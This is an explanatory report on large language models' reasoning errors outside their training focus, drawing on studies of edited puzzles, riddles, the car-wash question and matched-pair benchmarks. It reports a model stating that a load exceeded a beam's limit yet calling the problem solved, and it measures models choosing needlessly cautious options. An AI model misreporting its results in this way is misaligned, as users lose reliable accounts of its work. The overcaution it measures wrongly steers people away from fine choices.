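# Reasoning errors of large language models outside their fine-tuned domain, and how to detect and work around them

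## What reasoning outside a model's fine-tuned domain means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Some companies offer these models as general assistants, while others train them further on their own material to make specialised products, such as a tool that answers questions about tax law. The same model can do research-level mathematics and fail a question that most people find trivial, which researchers call "jagged intelligence". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economic analysis, describes the errors as local and opaque. A model may answer one prompt correctly and a similar-looking one wrongly, and users have no good way to predict which. How much this should worry the buyer of a specialised product depends on what each stage of training does to a model and which mistakes count as reasoning errors.

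### How a model acquires its abilities

Training begins with pretraining. The developer splits a very large body of text into tokens (words, parts of words or single symbols), has the model guess each next token, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right guess more probable. The developer doesn't program in the rules of grammar or arithmetic; the model learns as much of them as helps it guess. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) demonstrates the method on a small scale with the 15 puzzle, a toy with sliding numbered tiles. Each solved puzzle becomes a "sentence" in which the first 16 tokens record the starting board and each later token names the tile to slide. When a model trained to imitate these sentences guesses the next token, it is choosing the next move.

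A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the data are prompts with example answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A model fine-tuned enough to behave as an assistant is called "instruction-tuned". A model can be fine-tuned several times, by different firms, so in this report "base model" means the model a given fine-tuning run starts from, whether it is only pretrained or already instruction-tuned.

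Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reasoning models are trained to write a long one. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) explains why writing out steps helps. A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, which limits the computation per token however hard the question is. If the model writes down a partial result, it can use that result as input on the next pass, so a harder question can get more steps. The paper also cites a theoretical result about transformers, the design behind most language models. Given an input of length n, an idealised transformer that writes t(n) steps can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps. This doesn't show that training produces a model that uses its steps well.

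### Two meanings of "niche"

A question is in-distribution if its task, length, format and content are common in a model's training data, and out-of-distribution if any of these is rare or absent. The difference is one of degree, and outsiders often have to guess at it because they cannot inspect the data. It matters because a model can reach the same right answer in different ways. Nwadike and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that has seen three school-level math word problems with another that has seen 10,000. The first model may need real multi-step reasoning to solve its next problem, while the second may need to do little more than complete a familiar pattern.

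People use "niche" in two senses. One is the set of areas that a general model's training stressed, above all mathematics and programming. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in these two fields to RL, which works well where a program can check a solution and is harder to apply where success is less well defined. The article covered new tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. As a further reason for the imbalance, the critic Gary Marcus points out in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that developers can generate mathematical training problems cheaply and in any quantity, with guaranteed answers, but cannot do the same for the open-ended world. He concludes that success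 in mathematics will carry over to other fields less than many people hope. His argument gives a good reason to expect uneven performance across fields, but it includes no measurements of it.

There is now little doubt that AI systems can resolve some open mathematical problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that were open as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. They accepted only proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the problems (3%).

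The other niche is the target domain of a specialised product, meaning the tasks that its fine-tuning data represent. Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a base model on data from one such domain or task. The two niches can coincide, as in a programming assistant, but the RL for a tax-law tool's base model may have included very little tax law. An experiment in which a general assistant fails a simple puzzle shows a weakness outside the areas that its training stressed. This evidence applies to the tax tool only if the weakness remains after fine-tuning, which a further experiment would have to test.

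### What counts as a reasoning error

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) defines a reasoning failure as a response that departs significantly from expected logical coherence, contextual relevance or factual correctness. Including factual correctness makes the definition broad enough to cover errors caused only by missing knowledge, although the paper treats hallucination (fluent, confident fabrication) as a separate problem. A narrower definition works better for following errors through fine-tuning: a reasoning error is a wrong conclusion that a model draws even though the prompt supplied the necessary facts or the model already had them.

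The survey gives an example of this. Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier, but the chips inside are mouldy. When asked whether Mary is aware of the mould, the model correctly answered no. But it often failed to use that fact when asked what she would do next, and answered that she would report the mould.

Missing knowledge looks the same as a reasoning error from outside, but it has a different remedy. Nwadike and colleagues quote a test item that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" could not work it out from the question. A reference work could supply the term to a model that fails this item, but it would not help in Mary's case.

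An AI system that misreads a question may reason soundly and still give a wrong answer, because it answers a different question. In another case from the survey, Courtney says that 48 people attended a concert, which is an overstatement, and the question is how large the audience was according to Courtney. The AI system calculated how much Courtney had overstated the figure and answered 8.

A random slip is an error that a model makes on some runs of the same question but not on others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, grouped in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated runs and across the variants of a family. That drop combines random slips with sensitivity to wording,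 and 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception, so the study reveals less about reasoning than its headline figures suggest. It does show that one correct answer is weak evidence of a dependable ability.

Testers can separate these cases by asking about the missing fact in its own question, having the model restate the task, and repeating the original prompt several times. Some cases remain ambiguous after these checks. For example, a model that recommends walking to a car wash 50 metres away, as in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), has either missed the point of the question or failed to use something it knows about car washes.

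### The survey's classification

Song and colleagues sort failures in two ways at once, by the kind of reasoning and by the kind of failure.

Informal reasoning is intuitive judgment in everyday and social matters. The survey includes here weak working memory, errors about what other people believe, and biases that resemble human ones. In one test, two people each spend nine hours on home maintenance; models tend to answer "more" when asked whether B spends more time than A, and "less" when asked whether B spends less. Formal reasoning is the rule-bound handling of symbols in logic, mathematics and code. A well-known failure is the "reversal curse": a model trained on the statement that A is B often cannot infer that B is A. Models also fail to combine steps they can perform individually. Embodied reasoning is reasoning about the physical world, whether through text, pictures or a machine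 the model controls. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested whether four general-purpose models could steer a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones at low speed. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway mark. The car could keep moving while a model was still computing, so both slowness and poor judgment counted against the models.

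On the other axis, fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations are failures in a particular domain where people would expect the model to be competent. Robustness failures occur when a model that seemed adequate fails after a small change that leaves the task logically the same, such as new names in a word problem or reordered answer options.

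The scheme helps readers navigate a scattered literature, but its categories of failure overlap. For example, the survey classes cognitive biases both as fundamental failures and as a source of robustness failures. Many of its examples are also old. The score of 25.1% on a card-sorting task that tests rule switching comes from ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. The label "fundamental" is best read as a hypothesis about the cause of an error, which the next model could refute. The survey discusses fine-tuning largely as a remedy, though one passage reports that it worsens inconsistency in moral judgments.

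### A contrast from October 2026

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models specialist engineering problems about a steel beam on three supports, one of which sinks. The models had to work out what happens to the beam under a stated load and after the load is removed. In half of the problems, the load was more than enough to collapse the beam, so one of the requested quantities did not exist and the correct reply was "cannot solve".

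In tests on 11–13 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 of the possible beams but rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones. In separate questions it computed the limit accurately ten times out of ten, so poor calculation does not explain the failures. In one problem the load factor was 2.211 and the limit about 1.701. Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit, but it did not conclude that the requested quantity did not exist. It gave a value anyway and reported the problem as solved.

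The study also applies the distinctions between kinds of error to real replies. Three models (Opus 5, its predecessor Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) gave 74 answers to impossible problems about beams and, in a second set, spinning disks. In 27 answers, the reply itself contained the violation, or at least a limit below the stated load or speed, so these are reasoning errors in the narrow sense. In 29, the model had solved an altered problem, for instance one with a stronger beam at the middle support, which is closer to misreading. The other 18 gave no sign that the model had checked the limit. A text rule sorted the answers into these groups, and a blinded second coder only partly confirmed the results.

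The form of the question may have contributed to the errors, because a single label had to cover all four requested quantities, three of which remain valid beyond collapse. Yang and Wang tried a separate label for each answer, which helped on the original beams but not consistently on new ones. When they asked only whether a load or speed was feasible, Opus 5 rejected every impossible new design, including those it had accepted in full answers, and raised no false alarms. The model could therefore recognize impossible designs, but whether it did so depended on the request. In the survey's terms, this is a robustness failure in formal reasoning.

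The contrast is even wider for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rejected 2 of the 20 impossible beams, though some of its misses were calls that returned no answer. In the same month, Gemini solved 34 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day, according to the Russian news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026).

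Newer models have closed this gap. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra rejected every impossible design in the main set without a false alarm. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* goes further, claiming that with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression, and the 85.8% in Google's exam is evidence against extending it to frontier models in general. All of these tests can only show how a specific model performed at the time it was tested.

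### Three claims about specialised models

The worry about specialised products contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

A fine-tuned model can make both inherited and introduced errors outside its target domain. An inherited error is a reasoning error that the base model makes and that remains after narrow fine-tuning. An introduced error is one that the fine-tuned model makes on a question the base model answered correctly. Either kind can occur without the other. For example, if fine-tuning changed nothing outside the target domain, all the old errors would persist there and no new ones would appear.

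Finding out which of the two is happening requires comparing the models' answers question by question, because average scores can be the same in both cases. Suppose that a base model and its fine-tuned version each answer 80 of 100 out-of-domain questions correctly. The fine-tuned model may make the same 20 errors, or fine-tuning may have fixed ten of them and introduced ten others. In the second case, half of the old errors persist, and the fine-tuned model fails one in eight of the questions that the base model got right.

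Random errors complicate even that comparison. A model that fails 3% of the time, purely at random, makes about 16 errors per run on 544 questions, almost all on different questions each time. Anyone who compared two runs of this unchanged model would count about 16 errors as repaired and 16 as introduced. A sound test therefore requires asking both models each question several times.

The remaining claim, which concerns the developer's or buyer's choice of test, is that good scores in the target domain hide both kinds of error. A target-domain score averages over questions that resemble the fine-tuning data, so errors that appear only on other kinds of questions don't lower it. The score can also mislead inside the target domain if the test questions are so similar to the fine-tuning data that a model can answer them by completing a pattern. The claim would be wrong if target-domain scores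 predicted performance elsewhere, and checking this requires measuring performance both inside and outside the domain.

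## Familiar puzzles with a few words changed

A tester can find errors that familiar questions hide by editing a well-known problem so that its old answer is no longer correct. The original solution is usually widely available online, so a model can answer the original problem either by working it out or by reproducing a solution from its training data. These two methods lead to different answers on the edited version. If the model repeats the old solution, the memorised solution has interfered with its reasoning.

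### The chameleon puzzle

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make their answers obvious. In one of the original puzzles, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour.

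The chameleons can't all become the same colour, and remainders after division by 3 show why. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2. Both changes have the same effect on a count's remainder, so two counts that start with different remainders will always have different remainders. If all the chameleons were the same colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and their remainders would be equal. That can't happen, because the starting counts of 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2.

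The trivial version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. Malek and colleagues also moved the trivial version to a new setting, with 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Again, the Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, and everyone ends up supporting Chelsea.

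OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered correctly that all the chameleons in the trivial puzzle can turn maroon, but its reasoning came from the original proof. It defined S as the remainder when P + 2Y is divided by 3, where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, and showed that no meeting changes S. At the start, P + 2Y is 45, so S is 0. S would be 2 if all 47 chameleons were purple, 1 if they were all yellow and 0 if they were all maroon. From this o1 concluded that they can all become maroon.

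That doesn't follow, because a quantity that never changes can rule out an end state but can't show that any series of meetings leads there. Three purple chameleons on their own have the same S as three maroon ones, but they never meet another colour, so they stay purple. o1 did not mention the 15 meetings that solve the puzzle. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro also started calculating remainders, and it got the answer wrong.

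### Scores on the trivial versions

All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 79.4% to 17.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the originals, 93.8%, but managed only 62.9% on the trivial versions. (The paper's text gives the smallest and largest gaps as 9.1% and 54%, which doesn't match its own table.)

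Human graders also checked the solutions for leftovers from the original puzzles and found some in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of these, o1 gave a wrong answer with a solution almost identical to the original one. For example, a famous puzzle describes a politically active woman named Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, since the second adds a condition. The edited version states that Linda is active in the movement, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the movement. o1 explained the classic fallacy and chose the bank teller. Another six of the 38 solutions still reached the right answer, as with the chameleons, so a score based on final answers somewhat overstates how well the model reasons.

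These drops could have a different cause, such as a general tendency to overcomplicate easy questions. To test for this, Malek and colleagues took 64 of the trivial puzzles that had simple answers and used o1 and a Gemini model to rewrite them in a new setting. The rewritten puzzles keep the same logic and have equally obvious answers, but the famous wording is gone. A model misled by that wording should do better on these versions, while a model that can't handle the logic should fail both. All nine models tested did better.

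| Model | Original | Trivial version | Trivial version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

*Percentage of correct answers on the 64 puzzles, for six of the nine models that Malek and colleagues tested.*

The table supports interference from memorised text, but it leaves much unexplained. Changing the setting recovered only 9 of the 27 points that o1 had lost. The football fans may still resemble the chameleons closely enough to trigger the old proof, or o1 may have some other trouble with easy questions. And o3's score didn't drop at all on this subset.

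Two of the team's rules for selecting puzzles widen the gap between the last two columns, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The team told its writers to check that large models still got a trivial version wrong, and to edit it again if the models got it right. It also kept a version in a new setting only if the model that rewrote it could solve it. Models that took no part in the rewriting, such as GPT-4o, improved too, but the filter may have favoured puzzles that are easier for every model.

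### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured memorisation directly by taking 30 riddles from the internet and changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the day after he arrived.

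Nine models answered every riddle ten times. They averaged 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones. A group of 100 adults scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the edited ones. In 90.8% of the models' errors on edited riddles, the model answered as if there were a trick when there was none.

To test for memorisation, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 almost exactly. When a model's continuation matched a riddle more closely by one standard deviation, its odds of solving the genuine riddle were 43% higher and its odds of solving the edited version were 24% lower. If the well-remembered riddles were simply easier, the models should have done better on both versions. Interference predicts these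 opposite effects, which makes them more convincing evidence than a drop in the average score.

A model that has memorised a riddle's solution can still answer an edited version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 had memorised the same number of riddles, but Gemini answered 91.1% of the edited ones correctly and Opus only 30.1%.

The study's main limitation is that extended reasoning was off for all nine models. The prompt also asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which left very little room to compare the text with the familiar riddle. The scores therefore don't measure how often the same models would make these errors if they reasoned at length first.

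Scoring was also difficult. The researchers had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but found that some had other valid answers and added these to the key. The models did worse on the edited riddles whether or not these extra answers counted. A few items remain debatable. In one edited riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish and have one each, and the key requires four people. Three people, a grandfather, a father and a son, could also have one fish each, with one left over, but the key doesn't accept that answer.

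The comparison with humans is less fair than it looks. The researchers excluded eight answers because the participant already knew the riddle. That makes sense in a test of problem-solving, but models that had memorised many of the solutions were compared with people who mostly didn't know the original riddles. The experiment didn't test whether people who know the originals would also get the edited versions wrong.

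### When models write out their reasoning

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight models in June 2026, each with and without a chain of thought. One question was an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the usual version, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find the car behind one of them. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it. Switching to the remaining door raises the contestant's chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3.

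In the altered version, two doors hide sheep, and the contestant wants the "golden sheep", which a billionaire will pay a lot for. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the unchosen doors that hide a sheep at random, and the contestant sees the ordinary one.

If the contestant's door hides the golden sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If it hides the car, the host could have revealed either sheep and would have chosen the ordinary one half the time. Since the host revealed the ordinary sheep, the contestant's door is twice as likely to hide the golden sheep as the car. Staying therefore wins with probability 2/3, but several models answered "switch".

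The researchers also disguised classic paradoxes without changing their mathematical structure, so the known method still solved them. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average. Models without a chain of thought did worst, which suggests that writing out the steps helps. The evidence is thin, since the set of counterintuitive problems had only 20 items, and some of the stronger models recognised the original paradox despite the disguise.

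Interference also affects reasoning models in medical diagnosis, where mistakes can do serious harm. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution keeps someone from seeing a better one. It examined errors by three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B, in cases where a key piece of evidence pointed away from the diagnosis the model gave. Sometimes the chain of thought never mentioned this evidence. In other cases the model mentioned it but still gave the most likely diagnosis without trying to rule that diagnosis out. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented a medical mechanism to make the contrary evidence fit. These errors suggest that a model can use a long chain of thought to justify the familiar answer instead of checking it, but the categories are provisional because GPT-5 sorted the errors and human experts checked only part of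 its work.

### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used a simple question of their own instead of a famous puzzle. They asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

The researchers varied only the numbers, which should make no difference to anyone who understands the question. GPT-4 almost never gave the right answer, 5, when Alice had four sisters and one brother, but it was right almost every time when she had one sister and four brothers. Each version had 60 trials, so luck can't explain the difference.

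Control questions showed that the models had the arithmetic and family vocabulary they needed. They could generally work out how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls are in the family, which is M + 1 again. But they didn't reliably apply this knowledge when the question was about Alice's brother.

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of this work, added reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. The original question was public by then, so the researchers used newer variants, including one about male and female friends. On the friends question, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and OpenAI's o1-mini 52.9%. Reasoning models clearly outperformed conventional ones, but the accuracy of most still varied sharply with the numbers in the question. One model, made by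 fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored 94.3% on MATH-500, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 0.3% on the friends question. OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview did much better, averaging above 70% across three variants with little variation. The researchers can't rule out that these two had seen similar questions in training.

The researchers suspected this kind of leak because of how Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed. The model came out in June 2024, shortly after the original question became public, and answered it almost perfectly. Its accuracy fell sharply on a close variant that wasn't yet public, involving both Alice and Bob. To see whether exposure to the question could produce this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on examples generated from the original question, mixed with general instruction data.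 Its accuracy on the original rose from near zero to near 100% for most combinations of numbers, but remained poor on the variant with Alice and Bob.

For a buyer of a specialised model, the most instructive result of the Alice work is that fine-tuning fixed the model's answer to one question but not to a very similar one. A test made only of questions like the training examples would have missed this failure.

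GSM-Symbolic, another test from 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in school-level word problems from a standard test and added irrelevant information, and common models of the time became less accurate. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that the test never showed conclusively that strong models break down, since GPT-4o and even the much smaller Llama 3 8B handled its problems well.

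### What a failed edit says about reasoning

Malek and colleagues suggest that language models imitate their training data rather than truly reason. The experiments support a weaker conclusion.

First, a model might take the edit for a typing error and answer the question it thinks the user meant to ask, as a helpful person might if one number in a famous puzzle looked wrong. The model would then have misread its task rather than reasoned badly. The versions in a new setting can't distinguish this misreading from interference. The football puzzle has no famous wording to restore, so a model with either problem would do better on it.

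This explanation is hard to apply to every case. The golden sheep story, for example, is too long to be mistaken for a mistyped Monty Hall problem. Malek and colleagues also saw models that seemed to notice a change and then made up flimsy excuses for using the old solution. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) took more care to avoid ambiguity. They made 149 edited versions of 25 classic puzzles and reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer. Models from late 2024 and early 2025 still did significantly worse than humans on the edited versions, despite near-perfect scores on the originals.

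Fascendini and colleagues discuss a related defence, that looking for a trick is reasonable if almost every text that looks like a riddle contains one. They reply that a model doing this still isn't checking whether the content calls for a trick. Their data don't quite support that reply. The models used trick reasoning in 82.7% of their answers to genuine riddles but in only 49.7% of their answers to edited ones, so the content clearly made a difference. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share on edited riddles was 3.4%.

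Human errors are another reason for caution. The adults in the riddle study failed about half of the genuine riddles, often because they took the words too literally, but no one would conclude that they can't reason. Nezhurina and colleagues don't draw that conclusion about models either, although the title of their 2024 paper includes the phrase "complete reasoning breakdown". The larger models answered the Alice question unreliably, but when they got it right, the steps that led to the answer were usually correct too.

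With extended reasoning off, newer and more capable models did not always do better on the edited riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, up from 48.3% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 43.5%, slightly below the older GPT-4.1's 46.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 came last of all nine models.

None of these studies includes a model from the second half of 2026, and results on other puzzles changed greatly within a few months. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each failed all 200 puzzles of a Sudoku variant called Snowflake in April. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol solved hard Snowflake puzzles almost every time. The two sets of puzzles differed, and neither tested interference, because a program had generated the puzzles from scratch. Still, low scores on edited riddles from the spring of 2026 are poor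 evidence about current models. It would be worth rerunning the same 30 pairs on those models, with extended reasoning on and off.

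## Everyday questions with an unstated constraint

Everyday questions, unlike edited puzzles, often leave out facts that the solver needs but the person asking takes for granted, so a model has to supply them. In one such question, which spread across social media in February 2026, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there, but the short distance suggests walking, and many models recommended it. No well-known puzzle had this wording at the time, so these models were probably not repeating a memorised solution.

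The question had gone viral on X by 13 February, when 柯 (2026) covered it for a Taiwanese news site in *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？*, but research papers usually credit it to a Mastodon post of 15 February. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the poster had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and that all four recommended walking. In the original viral exchange, ChatGPT also warned that driving might get the car dirty on the way.

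### The first tests

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, soon ran its own test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Only 11 of the 53 chose driving on a single call. Over ten more calls, five models always chose it, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. The five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, while OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2 failed every time.

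Some of the right answers were based on reasons unrelated to the car. In all eleven calls, Perplexity's Sonar generated the argument that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. It recommended driving on that basis in the first call, but recommended walking in the next ten.

The data company Rapidata gave about 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better. These are a company's own figures, and Opper used them to promote its services. Ten calls per model is also a small sample. A model that chooses driving half the time will choose it at least seven times in about one of every six ten-call tests. The people had two buttons and little reason to think hard, so some of the 28.5% who chose walking may have been careless.

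Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking. This is a reasoning error in the narrow sense, because the reply included the necessary fact but didn't use it. Some commentators blamed the question for being unclear, which may excuse a few other replies but not this one.

### How the answer changes with distance

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much weight models give to the unstated requirement. They began with seven open-weight models, whose developers have published the models' internal numbers. Anyone can run such a model and read the exact probability of each possible next word. For each version of the question, the researchers calculated a score:

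s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model is more likely than not to choose walking, and 0 means even odds. At 100 metres, six of the seven models scored above 0 on all six phrasings of the car-wash question.

The researchers then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where the best choice does depend on distance. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would prefer driving to the car wash at every distance, so its score would stay below zero. Li and colleagues also expected its curve to be flat, because distance doesn't affect the requirement.

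None of the curves was flat. Each model's score for the car wash fell as the distance grew, in much the same shape as its score for the coffee shop. The car-wash curve was lower by a roughly constant amount, δ:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) − δ

At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B's score was 8.4 for coffee, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 in favour of walking, and 4.9 for the car wash, or about 134 to 1. The purpose of the trip changed the odds, but not nearly enough to change the model's answer. The model first preferred driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee. It treated the need to have the car there as one factor to weigh against the short distance, when that need alone should have determined the answer.

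The exception was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was right for a poor reason. It only slightly preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a modest shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer for the car wash.

Their conclusion is more secure for the other six models, which switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although distance should make no difference. The similar shapes of the curves are weaker evidence, because any two curves that fall steadily with distance will be strongly correlated. GPT-OSS-120B never switched. A model that fully accounted for the requirement might still favour driving more strongly as the distance grew, because a long distance is a further reason to drive.

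The scores also measure only a model's immediate preference, before it has written any reasoning, which can differ from the answer users see. GPT-OSS-120B chose driving in just one of Opper's ten calls.

### Five kinds of unstated constraint

To measure how common the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as walking when the distance is short. In 142 of the prompts, an unstated constraint makes the tempting choice wrong. The team sorted these constraints into five families and gave each prompt to 14 models ten times.

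| Type of constraint | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person on foot can't carry a sofa | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

*Average accuracy of 14 models on the 142 prompts in which the constraint applies, from Li and colleagues.*

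Presence constraints were the hardest for 12 of the 14 models, but accuracy on these questions varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91.1% correctly, GPT-5.4 60.6% and Meta's Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. The researchers also worded the misleading detail in 19 scenarios three ways, so that it pointed strongly, moderately or weakly to the wrong choice. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the strong version, 76.1% with the moderate one and 84.3% with the weak one, which agrees with the results for distance.

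The benchmark also included 141 rewritten prompts without the constraint, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. Here the tempting choice is correct. Eleven of the 14 models did worse on these prompts, and the average fell to 73.9%. Some models may have got the original questions right by favouring the more cautious option. The results can't confirm this, because the rewritten prompts also differed from the originals in other ways, including length, which differed by about ten words on average.

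### Testing with matched pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios, each with two nearly identical versions. The constraint applies in the active version, and a small edit takes it away in the removed version. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. The versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average.

Five people judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and at least four had to agree on the better action for a scenario to be kept. Two more people checked that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers finalized the questions before testing any model on them, then asked ten models each question seven times in July 2026.

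They scored the answers with a measure called selectivity:

S = pA − pR

pA is how often a model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and pR is how often it chooses the same option when the constraint is gone. Selectivity is 1 for a model that chooses driving exactly when the constraint applies (pA = 1, pR = 0), and 0 for a model that always chooses driving (pA = 1, pR = 1). An ordinary test includes only questions where the constraint applies, so both models would score 100%.

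Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the ideal than to the model that always drives, but its ordinary score was still misleading. It chose the cautious option in every question where the constraint was active and in 18% of those where it had been removed, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. Human raters chose that option in 96.5% and 9.8% of cases, respectively, for a selectivity of about 0.87.

| | pA | pR | S |
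|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| *Human raters* | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

*Selectivity of the human raters and six of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested on CORE-100.*

Ordinary accuracy, pA, overstates a model's performance when the model is needlessly cautious more often than it misses a real constraint. If pR is the rate of needless caution, the average accuracy over both versions is (pA + 1 − pR)/2. Ordinary accuracy exceeds this average by (pR − (1 − pA))/2, which is half the difference between the rate of needless caution and the rate of missed constraints. GPT-5.4 was needlessly cautious 31% of the time and missed the constraint 8% of the time, so ordinary accuracy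 overstates its performance by about 11 percentage points. All ten models were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a constraint. Scoring the pairs together also changed the ranking, and Opus 4.6 dropped from first to fourth.

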